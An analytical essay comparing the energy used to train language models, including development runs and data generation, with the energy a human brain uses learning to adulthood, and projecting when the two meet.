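Before a final run, developers train many smaller models to choose a design, select data and find suitable settings. The Allen Institute for AI has published the most detailed measurements of this work. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for the institute's OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. These runs used 459 MWh and the final runs used 913 MWh, so development added 50% to the energy of the final runs. The figures exclude energy used by server components other than the GPUs.

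Development took a much larger share of the energy for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final runs used 1,947 MWh of the roughly 12,300 MWh total. Experiments and failed runs used about 8,300 MWh, and writing and filtering synthetic data used about 2,000 MWh, slightly more than all the final runs together. These last two figures come from dividing the emissions that Morrison and colleagues report by the carbon intensity of the electricity.

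Development accounted for 82% of Olmo 3's chip-hours, excluding data generation. The 2026 paper gives the earlier share as about 50%, but the 2025 figures imply that development used a third of the combined energy. The increase was therefore larger than the 2026 paper suggests.

Much of the energy spent outside the final run went to stages that GPT-3 did not have. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's pretraining and over 91% in each later stage. Some of those later stages also use a lot of energy in the final run. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 98 MWh, 17 times as much as post-training the version without extended reasoning, mostly because the model generated long practice answers.

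For a model at GPT-3's level, the pretraining share is a better guide than the overall share. It implies that pretraining took 3.2 times as many chip-hours in total as the final runs, compared with 5.6 times for all stages.

Commercial AI companies also spend most of their research computing budgets outside final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of money, which may differ from shares of energy because experiments often leave rented chips partly idle.

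The OpenAI estimate also relies on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI had to assume how much of the company's research computing took place in 2024. Some of that research was probably for later models, so counting all of it toward the models released around that time would overstate the computing they required.

The final run can also shrink while total development compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its development as a whole probably used more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

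### Making the chips

No sound figure exists for the energy needed to make an AI chip. NVIDIA does not publish one, and Morrison and colleagues call the environmental impact of chip manufacturing "essentially unknown". In both studies, they assumed that making each chip releases 463 kilograms of carbon dioxide, a figure from an earlier study of the BLOOM model. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is 0.013 kilograms per hour. On that assumption, manufacturing accounts for about 4% of total emissions in each study.

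If all those emissions came from electricity as carbon-intensive as the supply for Olmo 3, manufacturing would add about 0.04 kilowatt-hours to each hour of an H100's use, or 3%. This estimate is rough because chip factories also release greenhouse gases directly. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, manufacturing would add less energy than development did for either family of models.

### Narrow and wide counts

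The narrow count is useful for estimating what a newcomer would have to spend today, which affects how quickly a capability could spread. Published methods and data are free to copy, so someone repeating a known recipe can skip most of the experiments. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works from leading companies could match those companies' results for a fraction of the original cost.

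If a newcomer needs new synthetic data, generating it still takes energy. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. At 0.34 watt-hours each, generating the answers would have taken about 4.4 MWh, more than a human brain uses by age 20.

The argument for the wide count is that a low-energy run depends on earlier runs that used more energy. Li and colleagues beat GPT-3's MMLU score with about 10 MWh in 2024, but only after their project had trained hundreds of models to find out which data worked best. A narrow count leaves out those models and so understates the energy needed to discover the method. The 3.5 MWh figure for a human learner likewise leaves out the energy other people spent producing the knowledge that the learner inherits.

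The two development ratios from the Allen Institute show which claims about crossing human learning energy depend on the narrow count. The table multiplies the energy of each final run by 1.5, the ratio for the earlier OLMo models, and by 3.2, the ratio for Olmo 3's pretraining:

| Training run | Final run only | Total at 1.5 times the final run | Total at 3.2 times the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
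| Matching GPT-2, January 2026 | 0.03 MWh | 0.05 MWh | 0.1 MWh |
| Beating GPT-3's MMLU score, June 2024 | 10 MWh | 15 MWh | 32 MWh |
| Repeating the June 2024 run on Rubin chips | 1.1–2.5 MWh | 1.7–3.8 MWh | 3.5–8 MWh |
| OpenAI's possible private match to GPT-3, 2024 | 1.8 MWh | 2.7 MWh | 5.8 MWh |

The energy used to match GPT-2 stays far below the brain's 3.5 MWh in every column. Even if final runs made up only a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI, it would be about 0.3 MWh. By either count, then, a model has matched GPT-2 with less energy than human learning uses, unless we also include the original GPT-2 run, which probably used 6.7 MWh.

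The claims about GPT-3 are less certain. The June 2024 run used more energy than the brain's 3.5 MWh in every column. It is below the whole body's 17.5 MWh only if development added little, which is unlikely because the project trained so many models. The projected run on Rubin chips and OpenAI's possible private match are both below 3.5 MWh in the narrow count, but including development could raise either above it.

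GPT-3's 1,287 MWh also covers only the final training run, so a forecast that starts from it should count only final runs throughout. Comparing it with a figure for a newer model that includes energy spent outside the final run would understate the progress since 2020. A forecast based on final runs can still overstate how fast total energy is falling. If the final run's energy fell tenfold while the ratio of total energy to final-run energy rose from 1.5 to 3.2, total energy would fall by a factor of 4.7.

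## Number of examples and energy per example

A learner's total energy use is the number of words it takes in multiplied by the energy it uses per word. GPT-3's training used 1,287 MWh on 300 billion tokens, or about 15 joules per token. English text has roughly three words for every four tokens, so GPT-3 used about 21 joules per word. If a person meets 200 million words by age 20, the 3.5 MWh their brain uses in that time comes to 63 joules per word.

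| | GPT-3 | Brain to age 20 | GPT-3 relative to brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 225 billion | 200 million | about 1,100 times |
| Energy per word | 21 J | 63 J | about one-third |
| Total energy | 1,287 MWh | 3.5 MWh | about 370 times |

By this count, the whole energy gap comes from the amount of text. GPT-3 used less energy per word than a brain does, but it was trained on over 1,000 times as many words.

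Progress since 2020 has barely changed the amount of text. The 2024 run that beat GPT-3's MMLU score with about 10 MWh still used 280 billion tokens. Its energy per token was only 0.13 joules, about 120 times less than GPT-3's. The reason is visible in the formula for a single pass through the text:

energy per token = 6 × parameters ÷ delivered efficiency

The newer model had 25 times fewer parameters, and its chips did over four times as much work per joule. It used about 0.17 joules per word, 370 times less than the brain, but needed about 1,050 times as many words, so it still used almost three times as much energy in total (1,050 ÷ 370).

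### How many words a person meets

The figure of 200 million words is assumed rather than measured. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on why AI models need so much data, assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is 210 million words by age 18 and 234 million by age 20.

Recordings of one child suggest a higher rate. Sam wore a head-mounted camera for 61 hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the camera captured around 250,000 words, or 4,100 an hour. Someone who encountered words at that rate for 16 hours a day would reach 480 million by age 20, and their brain would use 26 joules per word. But the recordings include meals and reading, when adults may talk more than usual, and one toddler's experience is weak evidence of a teenager's.

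A person would have to hear or read about 610 million words by age 20, or 5,200 every waking hour, for the brain's energy per word to be as low as GPT-3's 21 joules. The brain therefore probably uses more energy per word than GPT-3 did, but the difference could be small.

Scaling up Sam's recordings gives about 25 million words in those 19 months. That fits an estimate by Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, that toddlers begin to form sentences after 10 to 30 million words. Frank says a GPT-2 model that had seen only 30 million words would produce nonsense. Both claims appear in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), an article in the online magazine Futurism that retells interviews MIT Technology Review had published the day before.

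By age two, a child's brain has used about 175 kWh. Dividing that by 10 to 30 million words gives 21 to 63 joules per word, close to the figures for a 20-year-old.

Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2,000 words an hour, that is about a trillion words, and GPT-3's 225 billion would take about 19,000 years. These comparisons cover only the amount of text. A model that needs far more text than a person can still use little energy in total if it uses little energy per word.

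### What else the brain learns

The figure of 63 joules per word includes all of the brain's energy, although the brain also learns to see, move and deal with other people. If language accounts for less than a third of that energy, the brain uses less energy per word than GPT-3 did. But it would use less than the 2024 model's 0.17 joules per word only if language accounted for less than 0.3%.

We could instead count everything the senses take in. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates this at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 300 billion, a person would have received as many tokens as GPT-3, and the brain would have used 0.04 joules on each. The entire 370-fold gap would then come from energy per token. So whether people learn from fewer examples or just use less energy on each depends on what we count as an example.

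The essay argues that sensory data can't explain human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but not that experience outside language is unimportant, since a blind child still handles objects and hears people, and a deaf child still sees them.

An experiment with Sam's recordings shows how much sight can add to a small amount of language. Researchers at New York University trained a simple neural network on frames from the video and transcripts of the speech. Given four pictures and a word, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, according to Scientific American, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised many objects in pictures from outside the recordings. The network had no built-in knowledge of language, so some word meanings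 can be learned from a child's experience without such knowledge. However, matching nouns to pictures is much simpler than forming sentences.

Children's brains also have structure before they encounter any words. Frank (2023) gives evolution as one of three possible explanations for how efficiently people learn. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with patterns of brain connections that help them acquire it quickly. The LessWrong discussion *How does the human brain compare to deep learning* raises the possibility that lifetime learning is more like fine-tuning an existing model than training one from scratch.

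The *data black hole* essay counters that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. It gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion letters at two bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Evolution could still have found good rules for learning, which take far less space than the knowledge they produce. The essay also notes that finished models need many more examples than an educated person to learn a new skill, such as a programming language. If evolution's head start were the whole explanation, pretraining should have let them catch up.

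People and models also don't learn the same task. According to the LessWrong discussion, even GPT-1 was apparently better than people at predicting the next token. People rarely practise that skill, so the amount of text each learner receives doesn't measure how much it needs to reach the same ability.

The gap in data efficiency can disappear when people and neural networks are given the same task. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber et al., 2024) compared the two learning from labelled examples and found similar data efficiency. People seemed to apply what they had learned to new cases immediately, while the networks took longer. The task was narrow, but the result suggests that neural networks are not always 1,000 times less efficient with data than people.

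### Models trained on human-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child receives. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) limited training text to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another in *Call for Papers*. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited the number of words a model can process, counting repeats, to ten times the size of its dataset.

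BabyLM's organisers limited how often models could repeat the training text because entries that used more compute had scored higher in 2024. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that hundreds of repetitions would be unrealistic for a child and would favour well-funded teams. If an entrant distils a teacher model's predictions, the 2026 rules count the teacher's training words toward the word limit, so that a student model can't appear to have learned from less text than it did.

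The 2025 BabyLM Challenge received 32 models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test. Each question pairs a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. A model can therefore learn much of English grammar from 100 million words or fewer.

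Other abilities lagged behind:

- Every entry scored below people on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another.
- On a test of basic world knowledge, scores stayed below 60%, when guessing would give 50%.
- In a related study, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at recognising when a speaker breaks the usual conventions of conversation.

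Training on ten times as much text helped only modestly. On the organisers' combined language score, the best model trained on 100 million words got 63.0, and the best trained on 10 million got 58.3. The 63.0 came from a baseline based on the previous year's winner, and no new entry in that track beat that baseline.

None of these models is close to the GPT-3 level. Prompts in the MMLU test used to define that level include five worked examples. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from such examples. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

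Charpentier and colleagues report that the baseline had about 120 million parameters and processed 131,072 tokens in each of 12,330 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. Under the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took an estimated 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the efficiency of H100s training a GPT-3-sized model in 16-bit numbers, that would take 1.1 kWh, which a brain uses in just over two days. The real figure may be several times higher, because small models use large chips less efficiently.

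The baseline also used very little computation compared with a human brain, which performs as much in about 20 minutes at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training could therefore use much more computation on the same text and still use less than a brain does in a lifetime.

### Saving text by using more computation

Developers have a reason to try this, because the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year while the compute used in pretraining grows fourfold. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites those rates and examines what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Most of its experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, which is close to the assumed human total.

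The obvious methods are to go through the text repeatedly and to use a larger model. Both help at first, but then the model begins to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called *overfitting*. When trained on 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting with much stronger *weight decay*, which continually pulls parameters toward zero. The best strength for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew. The researchers also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called *ensembling*. Each model starts from different random parameters or is trained on the text in a different order, so it may learn different patterns.

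| Method, with 200 million tokens | Reduction in text needed |
|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay, one 1.4-billion-parameter model | 2.1-fold |
| Stronger weight decay, projected to unlimited model size | 2.3-fold |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models, averaged | 3.75-fold |
| Projected limit for unlimited size and number of models | 5.2-fold |

The five averaged models matched what the standard method would achieve with about 750 million tokens. To estimate the energy, we need the number of passes through the text. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model did best with 8, and the researchers generally doubled the number for ensembles, which gives 16. The dataset held 209 million tokens, so the total is:

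6 × 1.4 billion × 209 million × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

On H100s, that would take about 135 kWh, as much as a brain uses in nine months. The standard method did best with a 600-million-parameter model, and training it for 4 to 16 passes through the larger dataset would take 11 to 43 kWh. Averaging five models therefore cuts the text needed by almost three-quarters but takes 3 to 12 times as much energy.

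The ensemble also remained far below GPT-3, scoring 66.4% on PIQA compared with GPT-3's 81.0%, and 49.7% on the easy ARC questions compared with 68.8%.

Distilling an ensemble into one model reduces the energy needed to use it, but not the energy needed to train it. Kim and colleagues combined eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single model of the same size on a mix of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. But it processed 33 billion tokens in training, ten times as many as an ordinary model of that size trained with strong weight decay, and the eight original models had to be trained too.

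Training on less text doesn't always take more energy. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. Eight averaged copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored higher than one copy trained on 73 billion. If each of the eight made two passes through the text, together they processed 64 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the single copy. With four passes each, they would have processed 128 billion.

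Another approach, the recursive transformer, uses more computation without adding parameters by sending each token through the same layers several times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM as a test because the competition limits words and repetitions but not FLOP.

Larger models alone probably can't close the gap. The *data black hole* essay considers whether human efficiency comes from the brain's size, since the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. By the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much text as a model with the best balance of size and data. It would need about half as much text as GPT-3, because GPT-3 was already very large for its amount of text. The formula assumes standard training. Kim and colleagues found that larger models helped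 more with stronger weight decay, but they still projected only a 2.3-fold saving from unlimited size.

### If models learned as much per word as people

Suppose a model of GPT-3's size could reach GPT-3's level in one pass through 200 million words, or about 267 million tokens. Training would take 1.1 MWh on GPT-3's original chips and 0.27 MWh on H100s. Both are well below the 3.5 MWh for human learning, so training a model to GPT-3's level would already have taken less energy than human learning in 2020.

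However, learning more from each word may take more computation per word. On H100s, the human figure of 3.5 MWh would allow only 13 times as much computation per word as GPT-3 used. Kim and colleagues trained five models for 16 passes each, which took 80 times as much computation as training one of them for a single pass. An 80-fold increase would raise the 0.27 MWh to 22 MWh, six times the human figure.

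A model with 100 trillion parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the brain, would use even more energy. One pass through 200 million words would take about 150 MWh on H100s.

People may learn so much from each word partly because their brains compute so much. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word a person meets, over 2,000 times as many as GPT-3's training used per word. A model that needed the same total computation as the brain would take about 600 MWh to train on H100s, twice what GPT-3's training would take on those chips. Carlsmith's full range gives 6 to 60,000 MWh. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also expects human-like learning to need more compute than current methods, but admits this may reflect a lack of imagination about alternatives.

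A model that learned this efficiently would be valuable even if it saved no energy. A developer could train a capable model on two hundred million words, or about 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, instead of a large part of the web. The *data black hole* essay argues that companies can afford inefficient training for common tasks because they spread its cost over billions of uses. Better use of data would matter more for tasks with few examples.

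## Estimating when the two energies meet

If the energy needed to train a model to a fixed capability level falls by a constant factor each year, we can calculate when the two energies meet from the energy of an initial training run, the energy of a human lifetime's learning and the yearly factor.

### The crossing formula

Suppose a developer trains a model using energy E₀. Each year, software progress divides the FLOP needed to match that model by s, and better hardware multiplies the FLOP delivered per joule by h. After t years, matching the model takes:

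E(t) = E₀ ÷ (s × h)^t

The crossing comes when E(t) equals the human figure, H. At that point (s × h)^t = E₀ ÷ H, and taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides gives:

years to crossing = ln(E₀ ÷ H) ÷ ln(s × h)

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked case because Meta published its chip-hours. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces the company's figures of 30.84 million H100-hours at 700 watts. Meta describes the wattage as adjusted for the data centre's overhead, but 700 watts is the H100's own rating, so the figure seems to leave out servers and cooling. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated energy by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, then by 0.75 because chips draw less than their maximum on average. With the same factors, and with software improving threefold and hardware 1.4-fold a year, the calculation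 is:

1. The chips' rated energy is 30.84 million hours × 700 watts = 21,600 MWh.
2. The full training energy is 21,600 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 39,400 MWh.
3. The ratio to human learning energy is 39,400 ÷ 3.5 = about 11,260.
4. The combined yearly rate is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2.
5. The time to crossing is ln(11,260) ÷ ln(4.2) = 9.33 ÷ 1.435 = 6.5 years.
6. Adding 6.5 years to July 2024 gives January 2031.

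We can check the energy in step 2 against the model's size. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing by 39,400 MWh gives 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, slightly below the 2.9 × 10¹¹ that Patel and Nishball's tests imply for the same chip.

Because the formula uses logarithms, errors in the starting energy matter less than errors in the yearly rate. Counting only the chips' 21,600 MWh as the starting energy would make the two energies meet five months earlier. Lowering the combined yearly rate from 4.2 to 2.4 would delay the meeting point by more than four years.

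### Dates for four starting points

The central rate of 4.2 combines threefold software progress with the 40% yearly improvement in chips. The low rate of 2.4 combines twofold software progress with a 20% improvement in chips, slightly below the 26% seen when the number format stays the same. The high rate of 14 combines tenfold software progress with the same 40% improvement in chips as the central rate.

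Nobody has published an energy estimate for a frontier run of late 2026, so the table uses 100,000 MWh as an illustration. At the GB200's estimated efficiency, that is enough electricity for 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is plausible because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 is a frontier starting point that does have a published energy estimate.

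| Starting run | Energy | Low rate (2.4) | Central rate (4.2) | High rate (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1,287 MWh | Early 2027 | Mid-2024 | Mid-2022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 39,400 MWh | Early 2035 | Early 2031 | Early 2028 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 310,000 MWh | Mid-2038 | Mid-2033 | Late 2029 |
| Illustrative run, December 2026 | 100,000 MWh | Mid-2038 | Early 2034 | Late 2030 |

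The illustrative run may be too small. If energy use had kept growing threefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would use nearly 1,500,000 MWh, almost 15 times as much as the illustrative run. The central date would then move by less than two years, from early 2034 to late 2035.

The crossing also moves later if the comparison is always with the newest model. Each year's frontier run starts a year after the last and uses about three times as much energy. The extra energy adds another nine months at the central rate, so each year's frontier level reaches the crossing about 21 months after the previous year's.

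Other estimates of software progress mostly fall between the low and high cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5-fold from growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates how much extra compute would have produced that growth with unchanged methods, subtracts the actual growth in compute, and attributes the rest to better methods. The estimate includes post-training, but the assumed effect of compute comes from only two model families. With 3.5-fold software progress, the energy of the illustrative run would fall to the human level in mid-2033.

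Support for the high case is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level fell by between 2- and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but it calls the method "quite unreliable".

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a different tenfold rate, multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down. That rate describes how fast the most capable models improve, and it doesn't apply to the crossing date because spending more on chips doesn't reduce the energy needed to reach a fixed level. Without the investment factor, the product is 4.5, close to the central rate, although the 1.5 refers to compute per dollar, not per joule.

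### Checking the rates against real training runs

The dates for GPT-3 are the only ones in the table that we can already test. A published run sets an upper limit on the energy needed to reach its level of performance. It can therefore prove that an assumed rate of decline is too slow, but not that it is too fast, because a more efficient run might have been possible. The evidence against a fast rate is strongest where people were trying hard to save compute, as Karpathy was when he reproduced GPT-2.

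This table compares the energy used in three documented runs with the energy that each rate predicts for the same date. The prediction for GPT-2 starts from 6.7 MWh in February 2019.

| Level reached | Documented | At 2.4-fold | At 4.2-fold | At 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's MMLU score and most common-sense tests, February 2023 | 108 MWh | 116 MWh | 25 MWh | 0.9 MWh |
| GPT-3's MMLU score, June 2024 | 10 MWh | 36 MWh | 3.7 MWh | 0.03 MWh |
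| GPT-2's CORE score, January 2026 | 30 kWh | 15 kWh | 0.3 kWh | 0.00007 kWh |

The high rate fails here too. It implies that Karpathy could have matched GPT-2 with 0.07 watt-hours, but his run used about 400,000 times as much. The 2022 crossing it gives for GPT-3 is therefore not credible.

The low rate is too slow for GPT-3's MMLU score, which Li and colleagues beat with less than a third of the energy that rate predicts. It does fit LLaMA-13B, which met the stricter definition of the GPT-3 level. The central rate is compatible with both GPT-3 results if we assume that nobody tried to minimise the energy. For GPT-2, the central rate predicts a hundredth of the energy Karpathy used, so it seems too fast for small models.

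In these runs, the training energy fell 2.5-fold a year for the full definition and 3.4-fold a year for MMLU alone. At the first rate, the formula gives a crossing in late 2026, and at the second, in early 2025. Both are later than the central date of mid-2024.

Starting from a newer run keeps GPT-3's inefficiency out of the estimate. Li and colleagues' 10 MWh in June 2024 was less than three times the human figure, so the two energies would have met by August 2025 even at the low rate. Under the stricter definition, starting from LLaMA-13B's 108 MWh in February 2023, they meet in mid-2025 at the central rate and January 2027 at the low rate. Developers can therefore probably match GPT-3's MMLU score with less energy than a brain uses by age 20, and may be able to match its broader abilities too. Confirming this would require training such a model.

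The same kind of inefficiency may affect the dates estimated from Llama, as Shah suspected. If a better-run project could have matched Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with half the energy, the central estimate of when the two energies meet would be six months earlier.

### Changing what we count

Using the whole body's 17.5 MWh, as Altman's comparison implies, makes the human figure five times as large. Every crossing then comes 13 months sooner at the central rate, 22 months sooner at the low rate and 7 months sooner at the high rate. Counting only the brain's waking hours lowers the human figure to 2.3 MWh and delays the central dates by three or four months.

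Counting all the energy used to develop the model, rather than only the final training run, makes the crossing later. Cottier and colleagues estimate, based largely on GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. If a future model's ratio is in that range and energy rises in proportion to compute, the central estimate of the crossing moves six weeks to a year later.

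These choices greatly affect the estimated crossing date for GPT-3, which is either in the recent past or the near future. For Llama 3.1 405B and later models, the date depends more on whether software progress stays near threefold a year.

### What could change the rate

In the central estimate for the illustrative 2026 run, the two energies meet in early 2034. This estimate uses a constant rate, which assumes that hardware and software will keep improving as they have. We can test that assumption by changing the rate of hardware or software improvement, one at a time.

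| Change in assumptions | New crossing | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware improves 26% a year instead of 40% | Mid-2034 | 7 months later |
| Hardware stops improving now | Early 2036 | 2 years later |
| Software can save at most 1,000-fold | Late 2036 | 3 years later |
| Gains from better data stop now | 2041 or later | At least 7 years later |
| AI doubles the pace of software progress | Late 2030 | 3 years earlier |

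For the central case to hold, chips and data centres must deliver 11 times as much computation per joule by early 2034 as those used for the 2026 run. If that run used GB200s, Rubin would supply nearly a threefold gain. The industry roadmap leaves room for a further 17-fold gain after that, so the physical limits of chips would not delay the crossing. Progress could still slow well before those limits and delay it, but even if hardware stopped improving today, threefold yearly gains in software would bring the crossing by 2036.

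Better hardware could not close the gap without software progress. The 2026 run uses about 29,000 times as much energy as human learning, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips can improve only about 200-fold over the H100.

The central case also requires better software to cut the FLOP about 2,600-fold. If the 2026 run took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would have to reproduce its abilities with about 9 × 10²² by 2034, less than a third of what GPT-3 used. That may be less than the minimum any method needs, because a model that answers questions on many subjects has to store a large amount of knowledge, which takes parameters and training.

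If the minimum is a thousandth of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, developers would reach it after just over six years of threefold progress a year. Better hardware would have to supply the remaining 29-fold improvement, which would take ten years from 2026 if hardware improves by 40% a year. If the minimum were a hundredth of the original, hardware would have to improve 286-fold, which conventional chips probably could not do.

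Another way to set a minimum is to assume that adult-level learning needs about as much computation as a brain performs. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP over 20 years. Doing this with 3.5 MWh requires 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 28 times the midpoint estimate for Rubin. If efficiency grew 40% a year, it would reach that level in late 2036, but this would take more improvement than the industry roadmap allows.

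That date depends heavily on how much the brain computes. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP per second, today's GB200 is already efficient enough. At the high end, 10¹⁷, the two energies would not meet until 2050 even if chip efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, and it would have to far exceed the estimated limits of current technology.

On a logarithmic scale, better data supplied about two-thirds of the progress that Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025. If the same share applies to the central software rate and gains from better data stop, that rate falls from threefold to about 1.5-fold a year, and the crossing moves to 2041. That date also assumes that hardware improves 125-fold, which exceeds the roadmap. If chips stop improving at the roadmap's limit and software continues at the slower rate, the crossing moves to late 2043.

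It is extreme to assume that data gains will end immediately. If they continue for three more years, the two energies meet in early 2038. But data gains are the weakest part of a long projection, because developers can remove the useless text from a collection only once.

**Faster research by AI.** AI systems could bring the date forward by improving AI methods. If they doubled the pace of progress, software would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. For the illustrative run, the two energies would then meet in late 2030. If the doubled pace lasted only two years, they would meet in mid-2032, about 18 months earlier than in the central case.

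Progress could accelerate more if each advance makes the next one easier to find. The Epoch AI newsletter essay describes a simple test used in models of this feedback. Researchers estimate how much extra software progress each increase in research effort brings. Progress keeps speeding up if this value is above 1, and the feedback fades if it is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

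The essay also explains why more AI researchers might help less than expected. If the most valuable methods work only in large runs, testing them takes a lot of compute, which AI researchers can't create by thinking faster. This dependence on scale matters even more for the crossing date, because the training run has to shrink for the two energies to meet. Gundlach and colleagues report that the compute budgets of notable models have instead grown 4.1-fold a year.

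The rate of software improvement will therefore probably fall as the run shrinks. Suppose that software improves tenfold a year for two years, while the run is still large, and then twofold a year. If hardware improves by 40% a year, the energy needed to match the 2026 run falls to the human level in late 2033, almost the same date as in the central case. The central date therefore doesn't require software to improve threefold every year, because faster progress early on can make up for slower progress later.

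### Published comparisons and forecasts

Most published comparisons of brains and AI training describe the current energy gap but don't estimate when it will close. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) states that brains use orders of magnitude less energy for learning over a lifetime than AI training does. This is true for frontier models, but not for Karpathy's training run that matched GPT-2.

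*Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), published in the same year as GPT-3, calculates that 1,000 kWh can run a brain for six years or train Google's BERT for 80 hours on 64 V100 chips. It presents this as evidence of the brain's efficiency. Because 1,000 kWh is less than a third of the human figure, the comparison can also be read more narrowly, as showing that the energy of one childhood was already enough in 2020 to train a useful but specialised language model for a substantial time.

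The closest thing to a forecast is a projection for individual operations in *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). If current trends continue, within the next decade a multiplication on a chip could use as little energy as a synaptic operation in the brain. The paper estimates that a brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, by multiplying 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses by an average of 0.7 signals per second and dividing by 20 watts. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey were less efficient than the lower figure.

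NVIDIA's specification for Rubin, 7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for a whole facility at peak speed, already exceeds the lower figure. Reaching the upper figure would take another fivefold improvement, or about five years at 40% a year. But this projection treats one signal at a synapse as equal to one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges is a simplification. It also covers only hardware, and a chip as efficient as a brain could still use far more energy to train a model if the training needed far more operations than a person's learning does.

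The same review equates the energy of training a 10-billion-parameter model with that of a human body running at 100 watts for 25 years, which comes to 22 MWh. Parameter count is a poor guide to training energy, though, because developers train models of similar size on very different amounts of text. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model took about 10 MWh, less than half the human figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million H100-hours, or about 1,900 MWh with the overhead used above, which is about 85 times the human figure. It scored 66.7% on MMLU, compared with 50.8% for Li and colleagues' model.

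### Which level to compare with a person

Each of these dates applies to one model's abilities, and none of the starting models has the same abilities as an adult. GPT-3 falls well short of an educated adult, so its crossing shows only that training a model to GPT-3's level of fluent writing and general knowledge takes no more energy than a human lifetime's learning.

Llama 3.1 405B is a better stand-in for academic knowledge, with an MMLU score of 85.2%. Meta's instruction-tuned version also scored 50.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Few adults know enough subjects well enough to match both scores. But the model can't learn to drive a car or look after a child from 20 years of lived experience, and its exam scores don't measure those abilities.

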